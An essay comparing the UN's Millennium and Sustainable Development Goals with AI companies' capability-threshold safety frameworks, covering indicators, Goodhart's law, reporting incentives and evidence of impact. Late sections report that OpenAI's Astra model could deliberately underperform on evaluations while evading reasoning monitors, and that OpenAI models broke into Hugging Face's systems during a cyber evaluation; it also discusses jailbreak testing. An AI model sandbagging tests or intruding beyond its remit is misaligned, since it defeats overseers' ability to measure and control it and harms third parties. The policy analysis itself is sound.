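# What the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals suggest about capability-threshold AI safety commitments

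## What are development goals and AI capability thresholds?

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are two lists of promises about poverty, health, schooling and the environment that United Nations member states have made since 2000. The MDGs had a deadline of 2015, when the SDGs replaced them, and the SDGs run to 2030. AI safety frameworks are policies published by companies that develop advanced AI models. Each framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will add once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

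Development goals and AI capability-threshold commitments are both public promises that depend on measurement, and in both cases the party making the promise does much of the measuring. Development agencies have worked this way for a quarter of a century and AI companies for about three years, so the development record may hold useful lessons for AI commitments.

### The Millennium Development Goals

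The MDGs originated in the Millennium Declaration, which world leaders adopted in New York in September 2000. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 189 signatory countries, 147 of them represented by a head of state or government. Most of the numerical targets are in paragraph 19 of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Millennium Declaration* (2000). There the leaders resolved that by 2015 they would halve the share of people living on less than a dollar a day, the share who go hungry and the share without safe drinking water. By the same date, they would ensure that every child completes primary school, and cut maternal mortality by three quarters and the mortality of children under five by two thirds. The rest of the declaration, which is much longer, covers topics such as disarmament, human rights, refugees and UN reform.

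*The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals* (McArthur, 2016) describes how the UN drew a list of goals from the Millennium Declaration. Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked Assistant Secretary-General Michael Doyle to pull out the promises that concerned development. Doyle's team found 18, labelled them "targets" and grouped them under eight goals: poverty and hunger, primary education, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, infectious disease, the environment, and a "global partnership" on trade, debt and aid. Ten of the 18 targets had a number and a date. Nine of those were due in 2015, and the tenth, on the lives of slum dwellers, in 2020. Seven of the eight targets without a number belonged to the global partnership, which contained most of the rich countries' obligations. After another world summit in 2005, the UN added three targets, for a total of 21.

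A *target* is a value that a government or company says it will reach by a stated date. An *indicator* is the quantity measured to show whether it has done so. Heads of government agreed to the MDG targets, whereas a working group of UN and other international agencies proposed the indicators in 2001, and experts kept adjusting them afterwards. McArthur insists that targets and indicators do not belong in the same political category. The 2008 version, UN DESA's *Official list of MDGs*, has 60 indicators for the 21 targets.

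A *baseline* is the starting year and value from which progress towards a target is measured. A promise to halve something means little without a baseline, and the Declaration mostly didn't specify one. UN officials chose 1990, partly because figures for 2000 would not be available for many countries for several years.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

Governments drew up the Sustainable Development Goals themselves, in negotiations that ran from 2012 to 2015 and involved thousands of outside contributors. All 193 UN member states adopted them. The 17 goals and 169 targets apply to rich countries as well as poor ones and cover issues such as climate change and corruption. Only about 30 per cent of the targets include an explicit quantity to reach, according to a count in IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026). Most of the others set a direction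 or a broad aim.

The Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) chooses the indicators. The UN Statistical Commission, the UN's top statistical body, set it up in March 2015. Its members are national statistical offices, and international agencies, which had led the equivalent group for the MDGs, attend as observers. The group could not alter the targets, which governments had already agreed, so it had to find a measure for each one as written. The Commission agreed the indicator framework in March 2017, and the General Assembly adopted it that July. The group has refined it every year since, with larger reviews in 2020 and 2025. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* page now lists 234 distinct indicators, which make up 251 entries because thirteen appear under more than one target.

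Each indicator has a *custodian agency*, the international body responsible for compiling its data across countries, which is a separate job from choosing the indicator. The agency develops the method, collects figures from governments, makes them comparable, reviews its estimates with the countries concerned, and computes regional and world totals. According to IAEG-SDGs, the shared database held 330,000 data points in 2016 and more than 3 million in 2025.

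Governments therefore report in two ways. Their statistical offices supply data to the custodians, and the UN uses those data in an annual progress report. A government can also write a *Voluntary National Review*, its own account to the UN of its progress, and present it to other governments at a yearly forum. The government decides when to submit a review and what to include.

### Following child mortality through the system

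Goal 4 of the MDGs was to reduce child mortality. Its single target, 4.A, was to cut the under-five mortality rate by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. The Declaration had promised a cut of two thirds from "current rates", so here 1990 replaced a starting point that the leaders had given. The target had three indicators: the under-five mortality rate, the infant mortality rate, and the proportion of one-year-olds vaccinated against measles. The first is the rate named in the target, and the other two help explain why it changes.

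The under-five mortality rate is the probability, expressed per 1,000 live births, that a newborn will die before age five if the death rates of a given period apply throughout those five years. Statisticians can calculate it from official registers in countries that record every birth and death. Many of the countries with the most child deaths have no complete register, so their estimates usually start with a household survey.

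Interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask women aged 15 to 49 about every child they have borne: the date of birth, whether the child is still alive and, if not, the age at death. Analysts then cut the first five years of life into short age bands. For each band $i$ they estimate $q_i$, the probability that a child who reaches the band dies within it. A child survives to five only by surviving every band, so the rate is

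$$ {}_5q_0 = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i). $$

Suppose there are only three age bands, and that 3 per cent of newborns die in their first month, 2 per cent of the survivors die before their first birthday, and 1 per cent of the rest die before their fifth. The chance of surviving to age five is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.941, so the under-five mortality rate is 59 per 1,000.

The published figure is an estimate that draws on several sources. A country may have half a dozen surveys and censuses that disagree, and the latest may be several years old. The UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation, which UNICEF leads, gathers them, discards those it judges unreliable, and fits a curve through the rest with a statistical model that allows for the typical errors of each kind of source. The curve gives a value and a range of uncertainty for every year, including years that no survey covers.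 Governments can comment on the estimates before the group publishes them. In 2015 the group's world figure was 43 deaths per 1,000 live births, down from roughly 90 in 1990, a fall of a little over half. The targeted cut of two thirds would have meant about 30.

The SDGs keep the same indicator but change the target. Target 3.2 asks every country to aim to reduce under-five mortality to 25 per 1,000 or lower by 2030. Because 25 is an absolute level, a country's progress can be checked against it without a baseline. The estimation group's March 2025 report put the world rate for 2023 at 37 per 1,000.

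Child mortality is one of the better-measured subjects. For many others, the custodians rely on *administrative data*, which are figures from the records of the clinics, schools and ministries that deliver a service. For example, school enrolment figures come from the schools' own counts of their pupils.

### AI safety frameworks

Commitments on dangerous AI capabilities began outside any summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Higher levels required stricter security and stricter controls on use.

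OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a "beta" Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and the capacity to act autonomously. It would release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would keep developing one only if it scored high or lower.

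Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, centers on "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and looks for the minimum set of abilities it would need for each.

The terminology varies, but the common element is the *capability threshold*, a defined level of dangerous ability at which an AI model requires stated safeguards. The accompanying *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model has capability X, the company will either have safeguard Y in place or delay the model.

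Governments then asked other companies to do likewise. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced together. The signatories undertook to identify and manage the risks of their models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open about how. Their most relevant pledge here was to state the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that the companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one at the time of signing.

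Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not), nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. California law has since required large developers to publish such a framework.

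Companies revise these documents often. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025 that replaced the earlier four levels with two, High and Critical. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

### Following biological weapons through the system

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it sets out the feared harm, the threshold and the response side by side. It counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the capability behind it. The risk must also be new compared with what people could do with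 the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In biology, the first concern is that a model will give attackers skills they lacked, making terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

The threshold comes from that fear. A model is "High" in this area if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the test is what a novice could do with the model that they could not do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole production process through laboratory equipment with no human help.

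No one can let novices try to build a weapon and count the successes, so companies rely on *capability evaluations*: tests, expert exercises or trials from which they judge what a model can do. OpenAI divides the making and use of a biological weapon into five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who adapt those stages for their own model of the risk, write the chance that an attack succeeds as a product over the stages,

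$$ P_{\text{success}} = \prod_i p_i, $$

where $p_i$ is the chance of getting through stage $i$ after clearing all the earlier ones. It is the arithmetic of the child mortality rate again. In this case, though, nobody has a birth history to fill in the terms, and Anterola and colleagues give no overall figure. Evaluators ask the model questions about pieces of the process instead. One common test has it troubleshoot virology experiments, another has it find the fault in a laboratory protocol, and a third poses long written questions about creating a threat.

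The result depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would score badly however capable it was, so testers commonly use a version that has not been trained to refuse.

People then decide how to treat the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

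Once a model is labeled High, OpenAI must protect its weights (the numbers in the trained model) against theft and have working safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For GPT-5, the safeguards included a fast classifier that flags biological content and a slower reasoning model that checks whether an answer would be dangerous and can block it. OpenAI described them in the model's *system card*, the document a company publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards. At Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

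Anthropic had reached a similar point three months before GPT-5. Its threshold at the time, as METR quotes it, was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy CBRN weapons. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent on the graders' scale, and those who also had the model averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so in May 2025 it provisionally applied its ASL-3 safeguards.

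It had sketched their design in October 2024, in a plan that Anthropic (2026) still includes in its log of policy updates. The plan had four layers: checks on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that filter questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new "jailbreaks", the tricks users find to get around a model's restrictions.

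Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the company's threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in a way that adds expected harm on a severe scale.

### Goodhart's law

Child deaths and weapons skills are both hard to observe directly at the scale that matters, so in each system people judge by something they can observe. This exposes both systems to *Goodhart's law*, which now usually means that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. He was referring to the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997, when she wrote about the auditing of British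 universities.

Measles vaccination coverage is an MDG indicator. In a hypothetical district where nobody's job depends on the figure, high coverage is a fair sign of a working health service, because both require staff, roads and refrigerators. If the district's budget depended on coverage, officials might vaccinate more children, as intended. They might also pull nurses off other work to do it, so that coverage rises while the rest of the service gets worse. Or they might record doses that nobody gave. Only recording false doses is *gaming* in the strict sense, which means improving the reported number without improving what it stands for. But both diverting nurses and recording false doses weaken the link between coverage and children's health.

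A test of a model's knowledge of virology is open to the same pressure, except that the convenient result is a low score. A developer could get one by making a model that knows less, but also by training the model to fail the kinds of questions on the test or by putting less effort into elicitation. How far the law applies in a given case depends on how easily someone can change the number without changing what it is meant to measure, and on what they stand to gain from doing so.

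## How far can a target be compared with a threshold?

A development target and a capability threshold each put a line on a scale and attach a promise to it, but the promises have different logical forms. Let $x_t$ be the value of an indicator, such as school enrolment, at time $t$. A government that sets a target promises to reach some value $x^*$ by a deadline $T$:

$$ x_T \ge x^*. $$

(For something like child mortality the sign is the other way round.) An if-then commitment involves two quantities, a model's capability $c_t$ and the strength of the company's safeguards $s_t$, and it has to hold all the time:

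$$ c_t < c^* \quad \text{or} \quad s_t \ge s^* \qquad \text{for every } t. $$

A country that was far off course in 2009 could still meet its target in 2015, but a company breaks its commitment the first time it has a model above the threshold $c^*$ without the required safeguards. While its models stay below $c^*$, it can keep the commitment with no safeguards at all. Nobody observes capability or safeguard strength directly, so the company works from its own estimates of both, and an error in either can make a broken commitment look kept.

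### Which way the pressure runs

A government usually gains by reporting that it has reached a target, because ministers can take credit and donors can see that their money worked. There are exceptions, since a government seeking aid may do better by looking needy, but a poor figure seldom helps the officials responsible for it.

A company usually gains by reporting that its model is below a threshold, because crossing one can delay its work and use extra computing. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only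 a broad goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing it covered. It had also stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also reacting to an incident, recounted in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

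For safeguards, a company wants to report success, just as a government does. The company also judges whether it has succeeded. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A company can also make success easier to report by choosing an easy standard. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safeguard levels in a way that made compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

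| Who reports, and on what | Convenient finding | Pressure on the reported number | A cheap way to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government, on a development target | The country reached the target | Towards success | Record vaccine doses that nobody gave |
| A company, on a capability threshold | The model is below the threshold | Towards low ability | Put little effort into elicitation |
| A company, on its safeguards | The safeguards are adequate | Towards success | Test them against weak attackers |

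Companies sometimes report the less convenient answer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold may have been too strong to deny. It had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws, and had found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. Acknowledging a crossing may also do a company far less harm when it can report adequate safeguards, so the pressure moves to the judgement about safeguards. Both explanations may be true, and one case isn't enough to tell them apart. High capability is also a selling point, which gives a company some reason to admit to it.

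A company's self-interest can most easily influence its capability findings when the evidence is unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Treating a threshold as crossed when there is doubt reduces the influence of self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this at times, which is probably the best reason not to assume that their capability findings simply follow their interests.

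Because the incentive is reversed, a sceptical reader should check a capability evaluation for abilities that testers missed, whereas in development data the suspicious figure is often a success that is too large. The closest development parallel is a death register, where mortality looks low if clerks miss deaths, just as a model looks safe if testers miss abilities. OpenAI's own framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Neglect and self-interest therefore both lower a capability score. A second, independent attempt at elicitation would help correct for missed abilities, much as household surveys make up for incomplete registers.

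### Other differences, and the lessons they weaken

The under-five mortality rate is an average over millions of births, so a miss can still be a large success, as it was when the rate fell by just over half instead of two thirds. Safeguards at a capability threshold exist to prevent rare and possibly catastrophic events, and averages are a poor guide to those. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A health ministry would celebrate a rise like that in vaccination coverage. An attacker, however, can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be

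$$ 1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83. $$

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's refusals, so this isn't an estimate of Astra's safety. It does show why one lesson from the development goals, that a missed target may still have been worth setting, applies less strongly to AI safety commitments.

Some industries set numerical limits on the probability of rare disasters. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of aviation, where regulators can specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures. AI developers have no comparable data. The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk but are only a proxy for it.

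AI capabilities also change much faster than development indicators. Between 1990 and 2015, child mortality fell by about 3 per cent a year on average, so a survey three years out of date would typically be wrong by less than a tenth. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and reached Critical by September. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Testing more often can make the tests worse. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than well. Development agencies improved their methods over many years and revised old estimates as better data arrived, but an AI company that waits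 for evidence of that quality may have replaced the model by the time it gets the results.

The SDG system covers 193 governments, enough for researchers to compare countries that improved quickly with those that did not, and for one missing report to change little. About a dozen companies have safety frameworks, which is too few for such statistical comparisons. Their thresholds also differ. The tables in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) organise Anthropic's entry by AI Safety Levels and Amazon's by "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

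Even with common definitions, a world average would be the wrong summary. A goal to cut child deaths has nearly succeeded if 190 of 193 governments meet it, but if eleven of twelve companies protect a dangerous capability, attackers can go to the twelfth. The development practice of computing regional and world totals is therefore of little use here, though agreeing on a common indicator may still help to identify the weakest company. Having so few companies does let outsiders study each one closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began to host outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026.

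Secrecy makes that kind of access necessary. Researchers with funds and permission can ask households about child deaths, but an unreleased model exists only on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders can test it after release, but the public version will refuse many of the requests that would reveal what it can do. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra came from a configuration for approved defensive work, not the default version. Secrecy partly protects commercial advantage, but it also protects the public, since a detailed account of how a model helps to build a weapon could help someone build one. Anthropic gives both reasons for redacting its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments it publishes of the overall risk from its models. The development lesson that agencies should publish their data and let anyone rework the numbers therefore applies only in part, and some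 of the checking has to be confidential.

Commercial competition may be the difference that most weakens the comparison. Vaccinating children in one country does not harm its neighbours and may help them, because less disease crosses the border, but an AI company that pauses lets its competitors catch up or pull ahead. Both leading companies have written this concern into their policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in which OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

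Anthropic went further in 2026 and separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the change. The company says it might pause in that situation anyway, but it hasn't promised to.

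Development goals offer little guidance on how to get a company to keep a promise when doing so means losing customers to a competitor that made none. Publicity and comparison with peers can encourage a government to do something good for its own population, but they are much weaker against this commercial pressure. OpenAI has called for collective action among companies, together with government measures to change their incentives. New laws already provide a little of this. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI 2026).

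The last difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A mother who answers a survey about her children has no stake in whether her country meets target 4.A, but a clinic that counts its own vaccinations may have one, and a model can be more like the clinic. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught by the monitors that read its reasoning. Testers had pushed it to evade them, so the result is evidence that it can do this, not that it is inclined to. Even so, it weakens the otherwise strong lesson about independent measurement. An independent survey team removes much of the conflict of interest when a ministry's figures are suspect, but an independent team can test a model honestly and still get a misleadingly low score.

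### Roadmap goals are closer to development targets

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also set goals for its own safety work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), most of them due within a year. By January 2027, for example, it aims to have a system that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, and central records of all its critical AI development. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades itself in a log of which ones it has met, postponed or retired.

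One of the first goals, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), has nearly all the parts of a development target. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its defences against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic would write a report comparing the two to determine whether it had met the goal.

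Like the SDGs, these goals are dated, public and non-binding, and the party that sets them benefits from reporting success. Competition matters less, because Anthropic chose goals that it expects to reach regardless of what other companies do. Unlike with the SDGs, no custodian agency compiles the results, and the public version is redacted. Most of the goals are also to build or publish something, whereas target 4.A was to reduce deaths. The resemblance seems accidental, since Anthropic traces the approach to its own earlier policies and its proposals for AI transparency laws, without mentioning international development.

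In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He says the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. A similar complaint applies to the SDGs, which no court can enforce. This similarity makes the development record more useful here, because it contains 25 years of evidence on what non-binding public goals can and can't do.

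### Which lessons should carry over

The lessons that depend only on a party measuring its own progress on a promise should transfer well. It helps to fix the definition and the test before the result is known, keep earlier versions public, look for what a report leaves out, and have someone else compile the figure. These practices don't require averages, long deadlines or many reporters. They fit roadmap goals best, followed by safeguards.

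Lessons about gaming apply partly to AI thresholds, because a developer benefits from a low capability result, while a government benefits from showing progress towards a development goal. Lessons about outside checking also apply partly. There is at least as much reason for checks to be independent in AI as in development, but the checkers need access to confidential material and have to consider whether the model is performing below its actual ability in tests.

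Three lessons from the development goals will probably transfer badly to capability thresholds: that partial progress is good enough, that careful measurement can take years, and that comparison with peers will sustain commitments. For the third, the most relevant part of the development record may be the MDGs' global partnership. Under its targets, most of which had no numbers, rich countries were meant to bear costs for the benefit of others.

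## Did the commitments change what anyone did?

A government can meet a target it would have reached anyway, and an AI company can keep a promise to add safeguards it was already building. To judge whether a commitment had an effect, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it. For the development goals, they have mostly estimated this from earlier trends. AI companies have used thresholds for only three years, so the evidence about their commitments consists of insiders' testimony and the order of events.

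### Trends before and after 2000

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, compared the speed of progress before and after the MDGs. For each indicator, they calculated how fast developing countries were improving before the goals and projected that pace forward as "business as usual". They then counted the countries that sped up and tested whether the average rate of progress had changed. They estimated that, by 2015, faster progress had saved at least 21 million more lives than business as usual would have, counting deaths of young children and mothers and deaths from HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis.

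For child deaths, the calculation works roughly as follows. Let $m_0$ be the mortality rate in 2001, $g$ the yearly rate at which it was falling before then, $m_t$ the actual rate $t$ years later, and $B_t$ the number of births in that year. The lives that faster progress saved in that year are

$$ B_t \left[ m_0(1-g)^t - m_t \right]. $$

Suppose a country has a million births a year and a child mortality rate of 150 per 1,000 in 2001, which then falls by 3 per cent a year to about 98 in 2015. If the rate had been falling by 1 per cent a year before 2001, continuing that trend would have brought it to 130, so the faster progress saved about 32,000 children in 2015. If it had been falling by 2 per cent, the projected rate would be 113 and the number saved about 15,000. A difference of one percentage point in the earlier trend halves the estimate, and that trend may rest on a few surveys that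 disagree. McArthur and Rasmussen present their totals as separate estimates under different assumptions, not as an average with a margin of error, and they warn that data quality varies widely between indicators.

Most of the acceleration came in low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa, where the annual rate of decline in child mortality rose by more than two percentage points on average. Primary school completion also rose faster in much of the developing world. Access to clean water and sanitation mostly followed its earlier trend, and forest cover shrank in many places. In Latin America, child mortality fell more slowly than before, though from a much better starting point. The Declaration had included drinking water alongside hunger and schooling, so this unevenness suggests that adopting a target was not enough to speed up progress.

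The results weaken two common objections to the MDGs, that all the progress was on course to happen anyway and that China and India account for the world totals. They don't settle a third, that economic growth caused the progress. McArthur and Rasmussen wanted to establish what changed, as groundwork for arguments about why. McArthur had a stake in the answer, as he discloses, because he had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised Kofi Annan on how to reach the goals.

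Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, had asked more narrowly in which year, if any, each indicator changed course. He used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to yearly data to find breaks in its level or slope. For every indicator, the model could place the break anywhere between 1992 and 2008, but the goals cannot have caused a break in 2000 or earlier. Friedman ran the analysis four times, on low-income countries alone and on a wider set of developing countries, each with and without the countries that most influenced the result.

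The four runs agreed closely. About half of the indicators showed no change of pace, and about a third accelerated before 2001. Progress on under-five mortality, infant mortality and HIV prevalence among young people accelerated early. The debt service of developing countries was the only indicator that began to improve faster in 2001 or later in every run.

Debt is a surprising exception, because it belonged to the global partnership goal, which had few numerical targets. But creditors can cut a country's debt payments simply by deciding to, which nobody can do for child deaths, and they agreed to several rounds of debt relief between 1996 and 2005. The indicator also measures debt payments relative to exports, so it improves when export prices rise, as they did for many poor countries in the 2000s.

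Friedman disagrees with McArthur and Rasmussen less than their headlines suggest. If a country's child mortality fell by 1 per cent a year until 1997 and by 3 per cent a year after that, Friedman's method would date the change to 1997. Comparing averages would show progress of 1.6 per cent a year from 1990 to 2000 and 3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015, which would look like an acceleration after 2000 even though the rate didn't change that year. If the earlier period is instead 1996 to 2001, which McArthur and Rasmussen use to estimate children's lives saved, the apparent acceleration shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.4.

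Friedman's dates also have problems. He took the World Bank's figures as accurate, but the child mortality figures come from a fitted curve, which can make a sudden change in 2002 look like a gradual one that began earlier. He also looked for a single change across the developing world as a whole. He allows that the goals may have sped up progress in part of it, such as sub-Saharan Africa, where McArthur and Rasmussen found most of the acceleration, or may have kept an earlier acceleration going.

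Friedman thinks the dates are early because the Declaration collected goals that governments had already agreed to during the 1990s, when campaigns for many of them began. For example, the World Summit for Children set a target for cutting child mortality in 1990. Development professionals who heard his results at UN forums told him they had expected them. If those earlier promises helped, his dates are evidence against the MDGs as a cause, but not against international goals in general.

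Even a clear change in trend in 2001 would not show that the goals caused it. Nearly every government had signed the Declaration, so there was no similar group of countries without goals for comparison. In the same years, aid also rose, many African economies began to grow faster, and cheap HIV drugs and insecticide-treated bed nets became widely available.

AIDS treatment is the extreme case. Few reliable national figures exist for the 1990s, so McArthur and Rasmussen used 2000 to 2002 as the earlier period. Very few people in poor countries were getting the drugs then, so almost all of the later expansion counts as acceleration. But the UN added a target for AIDS treatment only after the 2005 summit, when drug prices had already fallen sharply and large international programmes were already paying for treatment.

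Friedman tried to make up for the missing comparison group with control indicators, measures outside the MDG list that the goals were unlikely to affect. Almost none of them changed pace. The indicators on the list were therefore unusual in some way, but most of their accelerations came before 2001, so a likely reason is that the UN chose subjects that already had momentum. Subtracting the effect of aid doesn't solve the problem either. If the goals persuaded rich countries to give more, this would also remove part of the goals' own effect.

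### Aid, policy and language

Charles Kenny and Andy Sumner looked at some of these intermediate steps in *More Money or More Development* (2011) and concluded that the MDGs may have helped raise aid, and that rich countries' other development policies improved to a limited extent. They found weaker evidence that poor countries had changed their policies. Aid had fallen from about 0.33 per cent of donors' national income in 1990 to just over 0.2 per cent around 2000, and by 2010 it was back above 0.3 per cent. The rise came after the goals were set, but also after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gave donors new reasons to spend money abroad.

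The SDGs seem to have mainly affected language. Frank Biermann, Thomas Hickmann, Carole-Anne Sénit and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to April 2021 for *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022). They found that the goals had changed how governments and others understand and talk about sustainable development, but had seldom led to new laws or redirected funding. The review covers only about the first third of the SDG period, and budgets and laws take longer to change than speeches. Still, a government can easily adopt the vocabulary without acting differently, so the change in language is weak evidence that conduct changed.

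An AI company could similarly publish a safety framework and carry on as before. The important question for AI is therefore whether the thresholds changed the work people did inside the companies.

### Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 safeguards

Holden Karnofsky believes the commitments in Anthropic's safety policy changed what the company did. He worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, later advised Anthropic on its version, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, he gave his own assessment of the old one. The clearest success he identifies is resistance to jailbreaks. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy.

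A company that wanted to keep releasing better models had a reason to prepare the required safeguards in advance. Largely because of this pressure, researchers prioritized *constitutional classifiers*, which are filters trained using written rules about what a model may discuss.

By Karnofsky's account, though, much of the effort went into coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the live product and keep them running cheaply as both changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Partner companies that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people involved worked in different departments, had other priorities, and did not all agree about the danger. The policy gave them a stated aim and an officer whose job was to coordinate the work.

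The pressure continued after Anthropic switched on the safeguards in May 2025, because the company had published a report explaining why they met its standard. When someone proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. Publication had this effect whether or not the threshold was in the right place.

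Karnofsky is less enthusiastic about information security. The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its defences, but focused the effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make a model's weights harder to copy. He sees that focus as both good and bad. He is also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved as much priority as it received.

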